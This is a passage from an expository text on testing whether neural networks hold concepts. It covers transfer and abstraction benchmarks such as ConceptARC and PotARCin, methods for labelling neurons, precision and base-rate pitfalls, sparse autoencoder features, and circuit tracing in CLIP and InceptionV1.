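Memorised word combinations from task A would be useless in task B, because the words were different. General practice at translation can't explain the improvement either, because task C gave as much practice and didn't help. The most plausible explanation is that T5 and GPT-2 learned something about the grammar itself.

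A test on held-out examples from task A would have missed this. The networks that hadn't learned from ordinary text scored over 98% on such examples, yet almost nothing carried over to task B. T5 itself went through a similar stage, coming close to its best performance on task A about 48,000 training steps before it came close to its best transfer to task B. A researcher who looked only at task A during that stage would have thought that learning was almost complete.

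The design shows that a network had learned something reusable. It doesn't require the network to apply the grammar to new words immediately, since each network trained on task B before its test. Reusability is also a matter of degree. When An and colleagues changed only part of the grammar between the two tasks, training on the altered version still helped, but less when they changed how clauses nest than when they left out details.

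### One concept in many forms

A network that can use a concept in one kind of problem may fail when the same concept appears in another form. Odouard and Mitchell trained two networks on RAVEN puzzles and then tested them on new puzzles about sameness and progression. In one puzzle the colour stayed the same along each row, and in another each inner shape matched the shape around it. The networks had scored 73% and 89% on the ordinary test, but they scored between 44% and 68% on the new puzzles.

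*The ConceptARC Benchmark* (Moskvichev, Odouard and Mitchell, 2023) extended this method to 16 concepts, including *inside and outside*, *count* and *same and different*. Its puzzles follow the format of François Chollet's Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC). Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must infer the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. In one puzzle about sameness, the rule is to keep only the objects with the same shape, and in another it is to keep only the lines that point in the same direction. Each concept has ten puzzles, and each puzzle has three test grids.

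In 2023, people solved between 83% and 97% of the test grids, depending on the concept, and GPT-4 solved between 3% and 33%. By 2025, models could match people when given the grids as text. In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) found that OpenAI's o3 solved 75.6% of the grids on its first attempt when it could also write and run code. People, who saw pictures of the grids, solved 73% on their first attempt.

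Beger and colleagues also asked the models to state the rule they had used, and compared these rules with explanations people had given. In one puzzle, the intended rule was to remove the top and bottom objects. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro instead proposed sorting the objects by size, then by the number that stood for their colour, and removing the first two. This rule fitted all the examples but gave the wrong answer on the test grid. In other puzzles, an unintended rule happened to give the right answer. About 27% of o3's correct answers came with an unintended or incorrect rule, compared with about 7% of people's.

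A model may not have used the rule it stated, but in over 90% of the cases that Beger and colleagues checked, its answer followed from that rule. The comparison with people is less secure. For about 19% of people's correct answers, the rule was missing or too unclear to classify. People also couldn't have used the colour numbers, because they saw only colours.

When o3 received the grids as images, its accuracy instead understated its grasp of the rule. It produced the right grid 29.2% of the time but stated the intended rule 40.0% of the time. It often understood what to do but made mistakes in reading or drawing the grid.

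More recent studies use new puzzles and require more consistency. In *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) generated 1,600 puzzles for the same 16 concepts, with ten test grids each. They tested only models whose weights anyone can download. The best, Qwen3.5-27B, solved 63.5% of the test grids. It did well on *center* (83%) but poorly on *order* (40%), *same and different* (36%) and *count* (33%).

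Qwen solved at least one of the ten grids in 93% of the puzzles but all ten in only 23%. If its successes had been spread randomly across the puzzles, it would have solved all ten in about 1%. The 23% figure suggests that it had found a reliable rule for some puzzles. For most of the others, it had part of a rule, or a rule that it could not apply consistently. Testing each puzzle on a single grid can't distinguish these cases.

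The models may also group the puzzles differently from the way the researchers do. Their internal activations were more alike for puzzles that shared an operation, such as recolouring or moving objects, than for puzzles that shared one of the 16 concepts. Mondorf and colleagues caution that they have not shown that the models rely on this grouping to find their answers.

In *PotARCin*, Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026) varied what a model has to do with a rule. After seeing the examples in an ARC puzzle, a model had to write the rule as a program, recognise which new pairs of grids followed it, make up a pair of its own, repair a faulty pair and work backwards from a result to a possible starting grid. Five leading models from earlier in 2026, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, solved between 63% and 89% of the puzzles in the usual way. They passed all five of the other tests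 on only 21% to 58%. On 50 new handmade puzzles, they passed all five on 1% to 8%.

Some of this drop is inevitable, because five tests give a model more chances to fail than one does. To measure this effect, the researchers retested GPT-5.4 on 20 puzzles where it had passed every test. It failed at least once in 25.5% of trials when given each of the five tests once, and in 20.2% when given a single type of test five times. Varying the tests therefore exposed some failures that repeating one did not, but the difference was modest. Most models also ran at a low reasoning-effort setting, so the scores may understate what they can do.

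### Teaching a fact about some members

If a network represents dogs as a category, something it learns about spaniels and beagles should carry over to other dogs. Vaughan's pigeons generalised in this way, changing their responses to a whole set of slides after seeing only a few. With a language model, researchers can add the new fact by fine-tuning (further training on a small set of examples) or by knowledge editing (changing selected weights directly).

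A researcher could fine-tune a model on sentences saying that spaniels and beagles can carry an invented virus, then ask it about poodles, wolves and chairs. If the model has a concept of a dog, it should extend the claim to poodles more than to wolves. But a model that has learned only a collection of patterns might do the same, because the words "spaniel", "beagle" and "poodle" occur in similar sentences. A better test would ask about a dog that the text describes only indirectly, such as an animal that fetches a shepherd's flock, and compare it with a wolf described in very similar wording.

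The experiment also needs a control, because fine-tuning on a few sentences may make a model more likely to say that anything carries the virus. The researcher could teach a second copy of the model that spaniels and teapots carry it. If the belief spreads to poodles as strongly in this copy as in the first, the category *dog* had little influence on the spread.

How far to generalise a fact also depends on the examples. *The in-context inductive biases of vision-language models differ across modalities* (2025) cites a finding that people take a new word to mean Dalmatians if all its examples are Dalmatians, but dogs in general if the examples are different kinds of dog. The study gave models the name of a new category with one or three examples, varied the examples in colour, shape or both, and tested whether the models applied the name to further objects. Overall, the models tended to extend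 the name to objects of the same shape.

This is a weaker test than the virus experiment, because the models had only shape and colour to use. A model could pass by comparing each new object with the examples, whereas Vaughan's slides had no visible similarity that the pigeons could use. The grammar experiment comes closer to Vaughan's standard, since what T5 learned with one set of words carried over to a second set that shared none of them.

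### How large a change to make

All these designs require deciding how far the test should depart from the training data. If the change is too small, a network that has learned only a collection of patterns will pass as easily as one that has the concept. If the change is too large, it may remove information that even someone who has the concept would need.

In *Measuring abstract reasoning in neural networks*, Barrett, Hill and colleagues (2018) varied how much the test puzzles differed from the training puzzles. The puzzles were similar to those in RAVEN, and each had one or more rules, such as shapes getting darker along a row. The table gives the accuracy of their best network, which is now of historical interest. Guessing would give 12.5%.

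| What was new in the test | Accuracy on puzzles like those in training (%) | Accuracy on the test (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Only the individual puzzles | 63.0 | 62.6 |
| Shades and sizes between those in training | 79.0 | 64.4 |
| Familiar rules in new pairs | 63.9 | 41.9 |
| Rules that applied a familiar relation to a familiar property in a new way | 63.4 | 19.0 |
| Any rule about the colour of shapes | 59.1 | 12.5 |
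| Shades and sizes beyond those in training | 69.3 | 17.2 |

The result in the first row rules out almost none of the rival explanations, since the test puzzles were of the same kinds as the training puzzles. The result in the third row is more informative, because a network that had memorised each pair of rules as a unit would have failed on a new pair.

The last row is hard to interpret. The rules were the same as in the second row, and only the shades and sizes differed. Barrett and colleagues suggest that the network may have failed to perceive values outside its training range. If it could not tell two unfamiliar shades apart, it could not have detected that one was darker, whatever it had learned about progressions. Testing separately whether the network can distinguish the new shades would help to settle this.

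Geirhos and colleagues faced the same problem when they designed the cue-conflict test. According to Kim and colleagues, Geirhos's team first considered purer images such as sketches, but these were too different from the photographs that standard networks had learned from, so the team chose repainted photographs as a compromise. The low recognition rates on the repainted images suggest that even these were too different from ordinary photographs for many networks.

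A change can also be too large if the original examples don't show which rule the new version uses. In one ARC puzzle, every grid is three cells wide, and the position of a grey cell determines the colour of its row. One program generates new versions with wider grids and divides each row into three regions. That rule fits the original examples, but nothing in them suggests it. When Beger and colleagues tested the models' programs on such broader versions in *PotARCin*, accuracy fell to about 3%, but a person who fully understood the original examples might have failed too.

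Too few examples can have the same effect. Mondorf and colleagues trained a small network on three examples of each puzzle, and it solved 17.6% of the test grids. With 24 examples of each, it solved 77.4% of the same grids, so the first score would have been a poor guide to whether the network could learn the rules.

To find the right size of change, a researcher can try the test on people who have the concept and on a system built only from the suspected patterns before using it on the network. The people should mostly pass, and the system should mostly fail. For the dog neuron, a new photograph of a Labrador is too small a change because the system would pass too, and a scribble that nobody recognises is too large because people would fail. A sketch of a curled-up dog could work if people recognise it and a program that looks for ears, muzzles and backs does not.

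## Testing a single neuron on new kinds of example

A neuron only outputs a number, which isn't right or wrong in the way a network's answer is, so researchers have to say what the neuron is supposed to respond to before they can test it on new kinds of example. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes what would justify labelling a neuron in a language model "blue". The neuron should affect the model's output, which Freiesleben also requires, and its activation should be strong whenever the word "blue" appears and close to zero the rest of the time.

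Sensitivity and precision measure how well a neuron's firing matches a category. Sensitivity is the share of the category's members that the neuron fires for, and precision is the share of its firings that occur on members. Most labels come from methods that measure neither well, so these labels are guesses that still need testing.

### Labels from the strongest examples

The simplest method is to run a large collection of images through the network and look at the few that activate the neuron most. If the top 20 all show dogs, the researcher calls it a dog neuron. This method uses real images and takes little compute, but the top images are a tiny and unusual fraction of what activates the neuron.

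*Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (2015) describes a unit whose top nine images were all human faces. The unit also fired for the faces of a cat and a lion, so "face" was a better label than "human face", but the top nine images alone did not show this. Another unit responded to flowers, although none of its top nine images contained any.

Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) report in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* that some of the neurons they studied show a distinct change in pattern between medium and strong activations. A label based on the images that activate a neuron most strongly may not fit the images that activate it moderately.

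A researcher can instead look at all the images that activate the neuron above some threshold. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) shows mathematically why this can be unreliable. When strong activations are rare, many of these images only just exceed the threshold. A small change in the threshold can therefore add or remove many images, and the neuron may then seem to mean something else.

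The choice of dataset also affects what a neuron appears to represent. In 2021, Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues described a neuron in BERT, an early language model. The examples that activated it most strongly suggested different concepts in different datasets. Similarly, a collection of photographs without wolves can't show whether the dog neuron fires for wolves.

### Labels from synthesised images

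Researchers can also use feature visualisation to make an image that activates the neuron strongly. They start from random pixels, calculate how a small change in each pixel would affect the neuron's activation, and adjust the pixels to increase that activation. After many rounds, recognisable shapes may appear.

In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) value synthesising images that make a neuron fire strongly, because this method shows what causes the firing. Everything in the final image is there because it made the neuron fire more. If the photographs that make a neuron fire most all show dogs on lawns, the neuron might be responding to the grass, and a synthesised image full of green blades would reveal this.

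But *Feature Visualization* points out that the method usually produces one extreme example, while a collection of real images shows what activates the neuron strongly, moderately and weakly. Zhou and colleagues add that the synthesised images can look so unlike natural ones that people can't interpret them. These images are also a new kind of example, so the neuron's response to them may be poor evidence of how it responds to photographs.

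One remedy is to make several images at once and reward the procedure for making them different. *Curve Detectors* did this with neurons believed to respond to curves, and every image still showed curves. This is strong evidence that no other kind of stimulus activates these neurons about as strongly as curves do, though another kind might still activate them more weakly.

### Labels from marked image regions

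Network dissection, which David Bau and colleagues introduced in 2017, compares neurons with images in which people have outlined objects, parts and materials. It finds the regions where a neuron is most active and scores how well they match the outlines for each concept:

overlap score = area where the neuron is active and the concept is present / area where at least one of these is true

The best-scoring concept becomes the neuron's label if its score exceeds 0.04, the 4% threshold mentioned earlier. Suppose the neuron is active in 104 squares of a grid laid over the images, dogs occupy 104 squares, and eight squares are in both groups. Together the groups cover 200 squares, so the score is 8/200, or 0.04. A neuron that scored slightly higher would count as a dog neuron, even though about 92% of its active area lay outside any dog.

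A good detector can have the same low score. A neuron that was active for every dog's nose and nothing else would score 0.04 if noses made up 4% of the area of dogs. The score alone doesn't distinguish this neuron from the one that was mostly active elsewhere. The method also can't assign a concept that nobody outlined, so if the images have outlines for dogs but not noses, a nose neuron can only get the label "dog".

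### Why a dog neuron may fire mostly for other things

Suppose the dog neuron fires for 90% of images with a dog and 1% of images without one, and one image in 200 shows a dog. In a collection of 20,000 images, the counts would be:

| | Neuron fires | Neuron doesn't fire | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| No dog | 199 | 19,701 | 19,900 |
| Total | 289 | 19,711 | 20,000 |

The neuron's sensitivity is 90%, but its precision is only 90/289, or about 31%. More than two thirds of the images it fires on don't show a dog, because images without dogs are much more common. Its top 20 images could still all show dogs if dogs produce the highest activations.

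A test with equal numbers of dogs and other things would hide the problem. With 100 of each, the neuron would fire for 90 dogs and one other image, a precision of 99%. Researchers choose how many of the sketches in a test show dogs, so they can make precision almost as high or low as they like. It is more informative to report how often the neuron fires for dogs and how often for other things, since neither rate depends on the mix.

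The neuron's firing rates for dogs and for other things may both change when the style changes. If pencil lines excite the neuron in general, it might fire for 90% of dog sketches and 70% of sketches of other things. The 90% alone would look like excellent generalisation. By Bayes' rule, though, a firing multiplies the odds that a sketch shows a dog by only 90/70, or about 1.3. For photographs, where the rates are 90% and 1%, it multiplies the odds by 90.

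All these figures depend on how much activation counts as firing. A higher threshold usually lowers the sensitivity and raises the precision. Researchers should fix the threshold before they see the results for the sketches, because otherwise they could pick the one that makes the neuron look best.

### From a label to predictions

Researchers can test a neuron's label by checking whether it predicts the neuron's response to images they didn't use to choose the label. Olah and colleagues tested curve detectors in InceptionV1, an image classifier, this way. They drew artificial curves with different angles, curvatures and backgrounds. Each neuron fired only for curves near its expected angle, and did not fire strongly for straight lines or sharp corners. When the researchers gradually rotated a real image that activated one of these neurons, that neuron stopped firing and the neuron for the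 next angle started.

Olah and colleagues also describe a neuron in InceptionV1 that seems to respond to dogs' heads at any angle, and suggest testing it with a computer model of a dog's head seen from different directions. This would show whether the neuron fires at angles that are rare in photographs. They acknowledge that their tests can't rule out that some rare stimulus also makes a neuron fire.

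*Letting the neural code speak* (2026) used a similar approach with neurons in two visual areas of macaque monkeys. It described in words what made the neurons respond most and least, and used the descriptions to generate new images. For most of the neurons, the predicted responses to these images were as extreme as the responses to the most and least exciting natural images. This is good evidence that the descriptions captured something the neurons respond to, but errors in the predicted responses could make a description look better than it is.

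A vague description is hard to refute because almost any result fits it. *NeuronScope* (2026) breaks a neuron's description into single conditions, each of which could be false, then groups the related ones. The description "furry animals with drooping ears and a muzzle" would become three conditions, which researchers could test by showing the dog neuron sketches of only fur, only drooping ears or only a muzzle.

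### The Spider-Man neuron

Goh and Michael Petrov found CLIP's Spider-Man neuron by looking at the images that activated it most. According to OpenAI, it responds to pictures of spiders, pictures of the word "spider", and Spider-Man, in costume or drawn. OpenAI compares it to the Halle Berry cell.

No single visual pattern could explain these responses. A detector for the costume's red and blue wouldn't respond to a black word on a white page, and a detector for letter shapes wouldn't respond to a spider. One state of the network connects several very different appearances, which Beckmann and Queloz require for conceptual understanding before they consider specificity and causal role.

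The neuron's responses to costumes, comics, spiders and printed words are much weaker evidence of generalisation beyond the training data. All of these are common on the web, so this is probably a case of domain contamination. Their captions could all contain the word "spider", so training might have produced several separate detectors and connected them to one neuron, which would make the neuron a pattern collection.

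It is also unclear which concept the neuron would represent. A spider and Spider-Man are different things that share part of a name. On Millikan's account, a mental item that confused the two would be defective, however many forms of each it recognised. The Spider-Man neuron might instead represent a theme, such as everything to do with spiders. OpenAI describes CLIP's highest layers as organising images into a "loose semantic collection of ideas".

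To test for generalisation, researchers could retrain CLIP without any images that show the written word "spider", while keeping images of other words. If a neuron for spiders and Spider-Man also fired for an image of the word, CLIP must have combined its ability to read with what it had learned from captions. A collection of detectors learned one at a time would have no detector for that word.

### When a neuron fires too broadly

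CLIP's finance neuron responds to both piggy banks and the string "$$$". OpenAI's researchers could make CLIP classify a picture of a dog as a piggy bank by adding such text to it. Handwritten words in ordinary photographs often caused misclassifications too.

If the neuron's label is "piggy bank", firing for dollar signs is an error that lowers the neuron's precision, but if the label is "finance", it is a success on a very different kind of example. The network errs because it treats evidence of money as evidence of a piggy bank. A neuron can therefore generalise widely, and in a way that makes sense to people, while making the network less reliable.

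Other neurons reflect harmful associations. OpenAI found an "immigration" neuron that responds to Latin America and a "Middle East" neuron associated with terrorism. Testing the immigration neuron only on new pictures of immigration would not reveal its response to Latin America. The test also needs pictures of Latin America that have nothing to do with immigration.

### A city without a neuron

Looking for a single neuron can also fail when the network has the relevant knowledge. OpenAI's researchers noticed that CLIP could often recognise that their own photographs came from San Francisco, and sometimes even which neighbourhood they showed. But they found no San Francisco neuron, and the city didn't seem to break down neatly into concepts such as "California" and "city". They believed the information was somewhere in the activations, perhaps as a direction across many neurons or in a more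 complicated form.

CLIP therefore seems to recognise the city without having a neuron for it. Similarly, if the dog neuron did not respond to sketches of dogs, the network might still recognise them.

### The cat-and-car neuron

Some neurons, called polysemantic neurons, respond to things that seem to have nothing in common. The best-known example is a neuron in InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Olah and colleagues concluded in 2020 that it wasn't detecting anything cats and cars share, because the images they synthesised to activate the neuron showed eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts.

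AISafety.info, a website that explains AI safety, describes a way to check whether a neuron that fires for cats and cars is responding to a common theme. If the neuron represents sleekness, it should also fire for other sleek things, such as snakes and ferrets. According to the website, researchers who ran experiments like this on similar neurons found that the neurons fired only for cats and cars.

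Showing a new kind of example, such as ferrets, to a neuron that fires for cats and cars is a sound way to test whether it detects sleekness. A sleekness neuron should fire for ferrets, while a neuron with two unrelated detectors would not be expected to. But if the neuron doesn't fire, that is evidence only against sleekness and other themes that include ferrets, so cats and cars might still share something else.

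In October 2026, Nick Cammarata, a co-author of *Zoom In*, argued that they do. Zvi's *I Can See Everything* quotes Cammarata's essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, which describes looking again at the grid of cats and cars, asking what one thing the neuron might detect, and concluding that it was a V shape. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* reports that the neuron also reacts to fox faces and V-shaped flames, while rounded shapes push its activation the other way. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* adds that it fires for pool tables but not for a dobermann's face or a snail's shell.

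The flames are the most informative of these examples, because a neuron that only combined a cat detector with a car detector would be unlikely to fire for them. Foxes are less informative, since they look like cats. The dobermann helps to rule out a general detector for animal faces.

The V-shape explanation needs more support before it can replace the old one. It has to explain why the neuron responds to cat legs, and it would be stronger if flames and pool tables activated the neuron about as much as cats do. It is easy to find a theme after seeing the examples. Pool tables have corners, but so do books and windows, so a researcher should say in advance which of these count as V-shaped and then test them. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, objects that the essay's definition of a single-meaning neuron is too loose and that several of its examples still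 look polysemantic to him.

If Cammarata is right, the neuron represents a single category that is neither cats nor cars, and it generalises to flames because that category is simpler than anyone had assumed. The dog neuron could respond to sketches for a similar reason, for example because it detects a curve that occurs in the outlines of most dogs.

### How common such neurons are

Cammarata makes a broader claim about language models, based on a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, a large model with public weights. The audit counted each neuron's positive and negative activations separately. About 90% of these had one main job, often with small related offshoots, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remained unexplained. In GPT-2 XL, an older model, about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons had one main meaning, whereas Cammarata's 2023 project at OpenAI had interpreted only 1.7%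 of the model's neurons. Zvi warns that the old and new percentages are not directly comparable.

An offshoot can be very different from what the neuron first detected. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata calls this recursive generalisation. Each step makes sense, but the result could also count as a pattern collection, because the three share no single property. Whether the neuron has one meaning depends on whether a chain of associations counts as a single meaning.

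Cammarata also describes a neuron in a leading language model that fired mostly for "pr", but also for web addresses in Base64, an encoding that turns text into apparently random characters. When decoded, these addresses contained "pr" words, so the neuron was responding to a less obvious form of the same thing. A researcher who couldn't decode them would have called the neuron polysemantic.

### Features that cross languages and media

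Many researchers look for concepts in directions across neurons instead, using sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder takes a list x of a layer's activations and calculates the activation of each of its own features. In the standard design, this is:

activation of feature i = max(0, wᵢ · x + bᵢ)

The weights wᵢ define a direction, and bᵢ sets how far x must extend in that direction before the feature becomes active. The autoencoder then reconstructs x from its active features. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises high total activation, so that only a few features are active at once. A feature can represent something that no single neuron does, which may be how CLIP represents San Francisco.

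In 2024, Adly Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic found millions of features in Claude 3 Sonnet, including one that responds to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in pictures. This feature can also activate weakly for similar bridges or other San Francisco landmarks, so it is specific to the Golden Gate Bridge only if we consider just its strongest activations. Another feature, for transit infrastructure, responded to trains, ferries, tunnels, bridges and wormholes. Wormholes look nothing like the others and aren't usually grouped with them, but they are also a way of getting from one place to another.

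In 2025, Anthropic researchers described an eye feature that covers an even wider range of forms. According to Beckmann and Queloz, it activates for descriptions of eyes in multiple languages, for the colon in ":)", for the carets in "^_^", and for lines of SVG code (text that a computer turns into a picture) that draw eyes.

A line of code that draws a circle doesn't look like an eye, so resemblance to pictures of eyes can't explain the response. But a word such as "face" or "pupil" in the surrounding code might explain it, and the model may have seen similar examples in training, since text faces and SVG files are common on the web. A stricter test would remove all such words and put the same line into two files, one where the circle is an eye in a face and one where it is a wheel on a car. If the feature fired only for the eye, the model must have used the circle's place in the drawing.

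Some features were less specific than they first appeared. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* recounts that a feature researchers had labelled "God" might activate for any vaguely religious or awe-inspiring text, and even for text with no logical connection to God. Different teams mapping the same model also reported different features.

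### Why firing far from the data is weak evidence

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, use geometry to explain part of the problem. They treat a feature as the set of inputs that activate it. With the formula above, this set is everything on one side of a flat boundary. The boundary may separate dogs from everything else in the data, but the side where the neuron fires extends without limit into regions where there were no data.

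The same is true of an ordinary neuron that takes the previous layer's activations as input and turns negative sums to zero. If an input is extremely far away in a random direction, the neuron has about a one-in-two chance of firing. Real sketches are neither that far away nor in a random direction, but the neuron's response to a few of them could still be partly luck. Testing the neuron on sketches of other things would show how much of its response is luck.

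Zhang and colleagues therefore distinguish two standards. A group of features *separates* a concept if the concept's members activate all of the features and every non-member in the available data fails to activate at least one. The group *approximates* the concept if the match also holds, within some tolerated error, across all possible inputs. Good results on held-out data can support the claim that a feature separates dogs from other things, but they provide little evidence about whether it approximates the concept.

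They also trained autoencoders on a vision network's activations for nine of ten image classes, leaving out tench, a kind of fish. The learned features stayed inactive for most unseen examples from outside their category, but excluding new things more strongly could make them worse at detecting familiar ones. Combinations of features learned from the other nine classes could still partly detect tench. The fish were new to the autoencoders but not necessarily to the vision network, so this is better evidence that features are reusable than that a network can recognise an unfamiliar animal.

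### Whether labels hold on new data

Zhang and colleagues also checked labels on a task where the right answer is known exactly, which was identifying a word's first letter. They examined 36 sparse autoencoders for the language model Gemma-2-2B. For each letter, they found the feature that fired on the fewest text fragments while still covering at least 70% of those beginning with that letter. Only 5% of these features closely matched their letter. The feature for "b", for example, also fired for "getBean" and "listBox", and seemed to mean roughly "b near the start".

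The most plausible labels still failed on a wider range of text. One rule for describing the "b" feature scored 0.93 on held-out fragments but only 0.55 on the model's whole vocabulary. The second score is an F1 score, which combines sensitivity and precision:

F1 = 2 × sensitivity × precision / (sensitivity + precision)

Base rates alone can cause a drop of this size. The same hypothetical dog neuron would have an F1 score of 0.94 on a balanced test and 0.46 when only one image in 200 shows a dog. Whatever the cause in Gemma's case, the held-out score made the label look much better than it was.

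A neuron with a high score can also have several meanings. *DUNE* (2026) examines a neuron in a small Gemma model that scored 0.93 on an automated test of neuron descriptions, yet responds to both mathematical notation and everyday prose. DUNE divides such neurons into subunits with more specific patterns, and it divided this one into 24.

### What a guarantee can cover

Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, prove limits on how wrong such scores can be. Suppose a researcher compares a neuron with each concept on a list, using n images drawn at random, and measures accuracy, which is how often the neuron's firing agrees with the presence of the concept. With probability at least 1 − δ, the error in every measured accuracy is at most:

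√(ln(2 × number of concepts / δ) / 2n)

With 1,000 concepts, 10,000 images and δ set to 0.05, the error is at most 2.3 percentage points. The formula accounts for the risk that one of many wrong concepts will match the neuron by chance, and this limit rises only slowly as more concepts are added.

For precision, n is only the number of images for which the neuron fires. If it fires for 5% of the 10,000 images, n is 500 and the possible error grows to about 10 points. For sensitivity, n is the number of images that show the concept. If one image in 1,000 shows it, n is 10 and the possible error is 73 points, which makes the guarantee almost useless.

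Accuracy has the tightest guarantee but can be the least informative measure. In one simulation by Yan and colleagues, the concept appears in 0.1% of images and the neuron fires for 5%. The neuron detects the concept 90% of the time, but only 1.8% of its firings are for images that contain it. Its accuracy is still about 95%, and a neuron that never fired would be 99.9% accurate.

Yan and colleagues also show how to express uncertainty about the label. They repeatedly resample the images, find the best label for each sample, and collect these labels into a set that should include the right one with a chosen probability. If some samples give "dog" and others "wolf", the researcher knows which further images to test.

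These guarantees require the images to be a random sample of the kind of image the conclusion is about. The paper gives the example of a neuron in a chest X-ray model that seems to detect cloudy areas in the lungs but responds to markings specific to one hospital. More X-rays from the same hospital might never expose the mistake, because the markings would be there too. Similarly, no number of photographs can guarantee that the label "dog" will hold for sketches. That guarantee would require a random sample of sketches, most of them showing things other than dogs.

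## Tracing what makes a neuron respond and what it affects

A neuron's label describes only when the neuron fires, even if the label holds for every sketch tested. Two neurons can fire for the same images even though the network computes their activations differently, and one may affect the network's answers while the other does not. To tell such neurons apart, researchers trace the connections leading into them, then change their activations and see how the output changes.

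### Separate detectors or a shared route

Suppose a network has trained on photographs, drawings and images of written words, and its dog neuron fires for dogs in all three. The neuron could be a union of separate detectors, one for photographed dogs, one for drawn dogs and one for the letters "dog". It would add up their outputs, so it would fire whenever any of them does.

The three styles could instead reach the neuron by a shared route. The early layers would still have to process them differently, because fur, pencil lines and letters have little in common. But these layers would turn all three into the same intermediate features, perhaps for a muzzle, four legs and a tail, and a single dog detector would use those features.

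The two designs should behave differently when the training data show a category in only some styles. Suppose the data also contain okapis, but only in photographs. A network built from unions will form a detector for photographed okapis, which a drawing won't activate. A network with a shared route has learned from drawings of other animals to recognise legs and muzzles in pencil lines, so its okapi detector should fire for the drawing. Neither network can recognise the written word "okapi" unless something in training connected the word with the animal, because the spelling doesn't indicate what an okapi looks like. Failing to recognise the word is therefore not evidence against a shared route.

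The designs also respond differently when a detector is switched off. A union that loses its detector for drawn dogs will still fire for photographs and words, but a shared route has a single dog detector, so switching it off stops the response to all three.

### CLIP with categories missing from one style

*When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?* (2025) reports an experiment much like the okapi case. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues trained CLIP models from scratch on natural images and images in up to five other styles, covering 345 categories. For each style in turn, they tested the models on 15 categories, including lions, pizzas and traffic lights. The table gives the percentage of test images each model classified correctly. Guessing would give 0.3%.

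| Training images | Clip art | Infographics | Paintings | Sketches | Doodles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural images only | 20.3 | 11.8 | 34.1 | 19.5 | 0.8 |
| Natural images and the four styles not tested | 27.4 | 13.6 | 33.8 | 30.1 | 4.8 |
| Natural images and the test style, without the 15 categories | 17.1 | 10.8 | 31.4 | 19.2 | 2.0 |
| Natural images and all five styles, with the 15 categories missing only from the test style | 27.6 | 12.7 | 34.6 | 28.1 | 1.7 |
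| Natural images and all five styles, with nothing missing | 36.6 | 18.8 | 41.8 | 44.3 | 51.5 |

Each figure is the average of three training runs.

Training on more styles helped most with clip art and sketches. Models trained on everything except sketches of the 15 categories classified 28.1% of those sketches correctly, compared with 19.5% for models trained on natural images alone and 44.3% for models trained with nothing missing. This suggests that sketches and other styles only partly share a route through the network. When Kempf and colleagues added the missing sketches in stages, accuracy rose roughly in proportion to the number added, whereas a few should have been enough if the route were fully shared.

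Surprisingly, training on sketches of other categories didn't help the models recognise sketches of the 15 test categories. Kempf and colleagues suspected that the models had learned the shortcut that a sketch always shows one of the categories they had seen as sketches. When they replaced those sketches with sketches of things that were not possible answers in the test, accuracy rose from 28.1% to 36.9%. A network can therefore fail on a new combination of style and category because of what it has learned about likely answers, even if it has useful features for both the style and the category.

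The doodles look like a case of separate detectors. A model trained on all five styles recognised 50.7% of doodles from categories it had seen as doodles, but only 1.7% from the 15 categories it had not. Half of the training captions named the style, which might have taught the model to keep doodles apart. With neutral captions, the final activations for doodles moved closer to those for other styles, but accuracy on the 15 categories was still 0.7%.

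Kempf and colleagues therefore compared the earlier layers in two ways. To measure representational similarity, they averaged the activations for each category in each style and recorded how similar every pair of categories was. Two styles score highly if, for example, lions are closer to penguins than to tractors in both. To measure circuit similarity, they followed three steps:

1. For each category in each style, they estimated how much setting each neuron to zero would change the category's score, and kept the most important 10% of neurons in each layer.
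2. For each of these neurons, they found the three earlier neurons that influenced it most. The neurons and their connections made up the circuit.
3. They compared the circuits for the same category in different styles, by the share of neurons in common and by a score from 0 to 1 that also takes the connections into account.

Doodles had the lowest similarity to other styles on every measure. Their average circuit score was 0.218, compared with 0.268 for the other styles. Kempf and colleagues conclude that generalisation requires enough shared intermediate features and circuits.

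The evidence fits this conclusion but doesn't establish it. The difference in scores is modest and concerns one unusual style, and nobody increased the sharing to see whether accuracy improved. The shortcut may also have contributed, because models that had seen no doodles did slightly better, at 4.8%. That score is still too low for the shortcut to be the whole explanation.

### A union inside a dog-head detector

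A network that responds to a union of cases may still have an abstraction. Olah and colleagues traced the connections behind the InceptionV1 neuron that responds to dogs' heads at any angle. Over three layers, the network has one set of neurons for heads that face left and a mirrored set for heads that face right. Each set inhibits the other. Later neurons respond to both, which Olah and colleagues call "unioning over cases".

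The neurons for a head with a neck respond only when the head is on the correct side, so the network isn't simply looking for eyes, fur and a snout in any arrangement. Where the two pathways join, the connections align the snouts of left-facing and right-facing heads at the same point. Some parts of heads also influence the later neurons directly, so the pathways aren't the whole mechanism.

The cat-and-car neuron, as originally interpreted, is also a union, and it combines its cases with much the same arithmetic. But left-facing and right-facing heads are views of the same kind of thing, and a simple transformation turns one into the other, whereas cat faces and car fronts are not related in this way.

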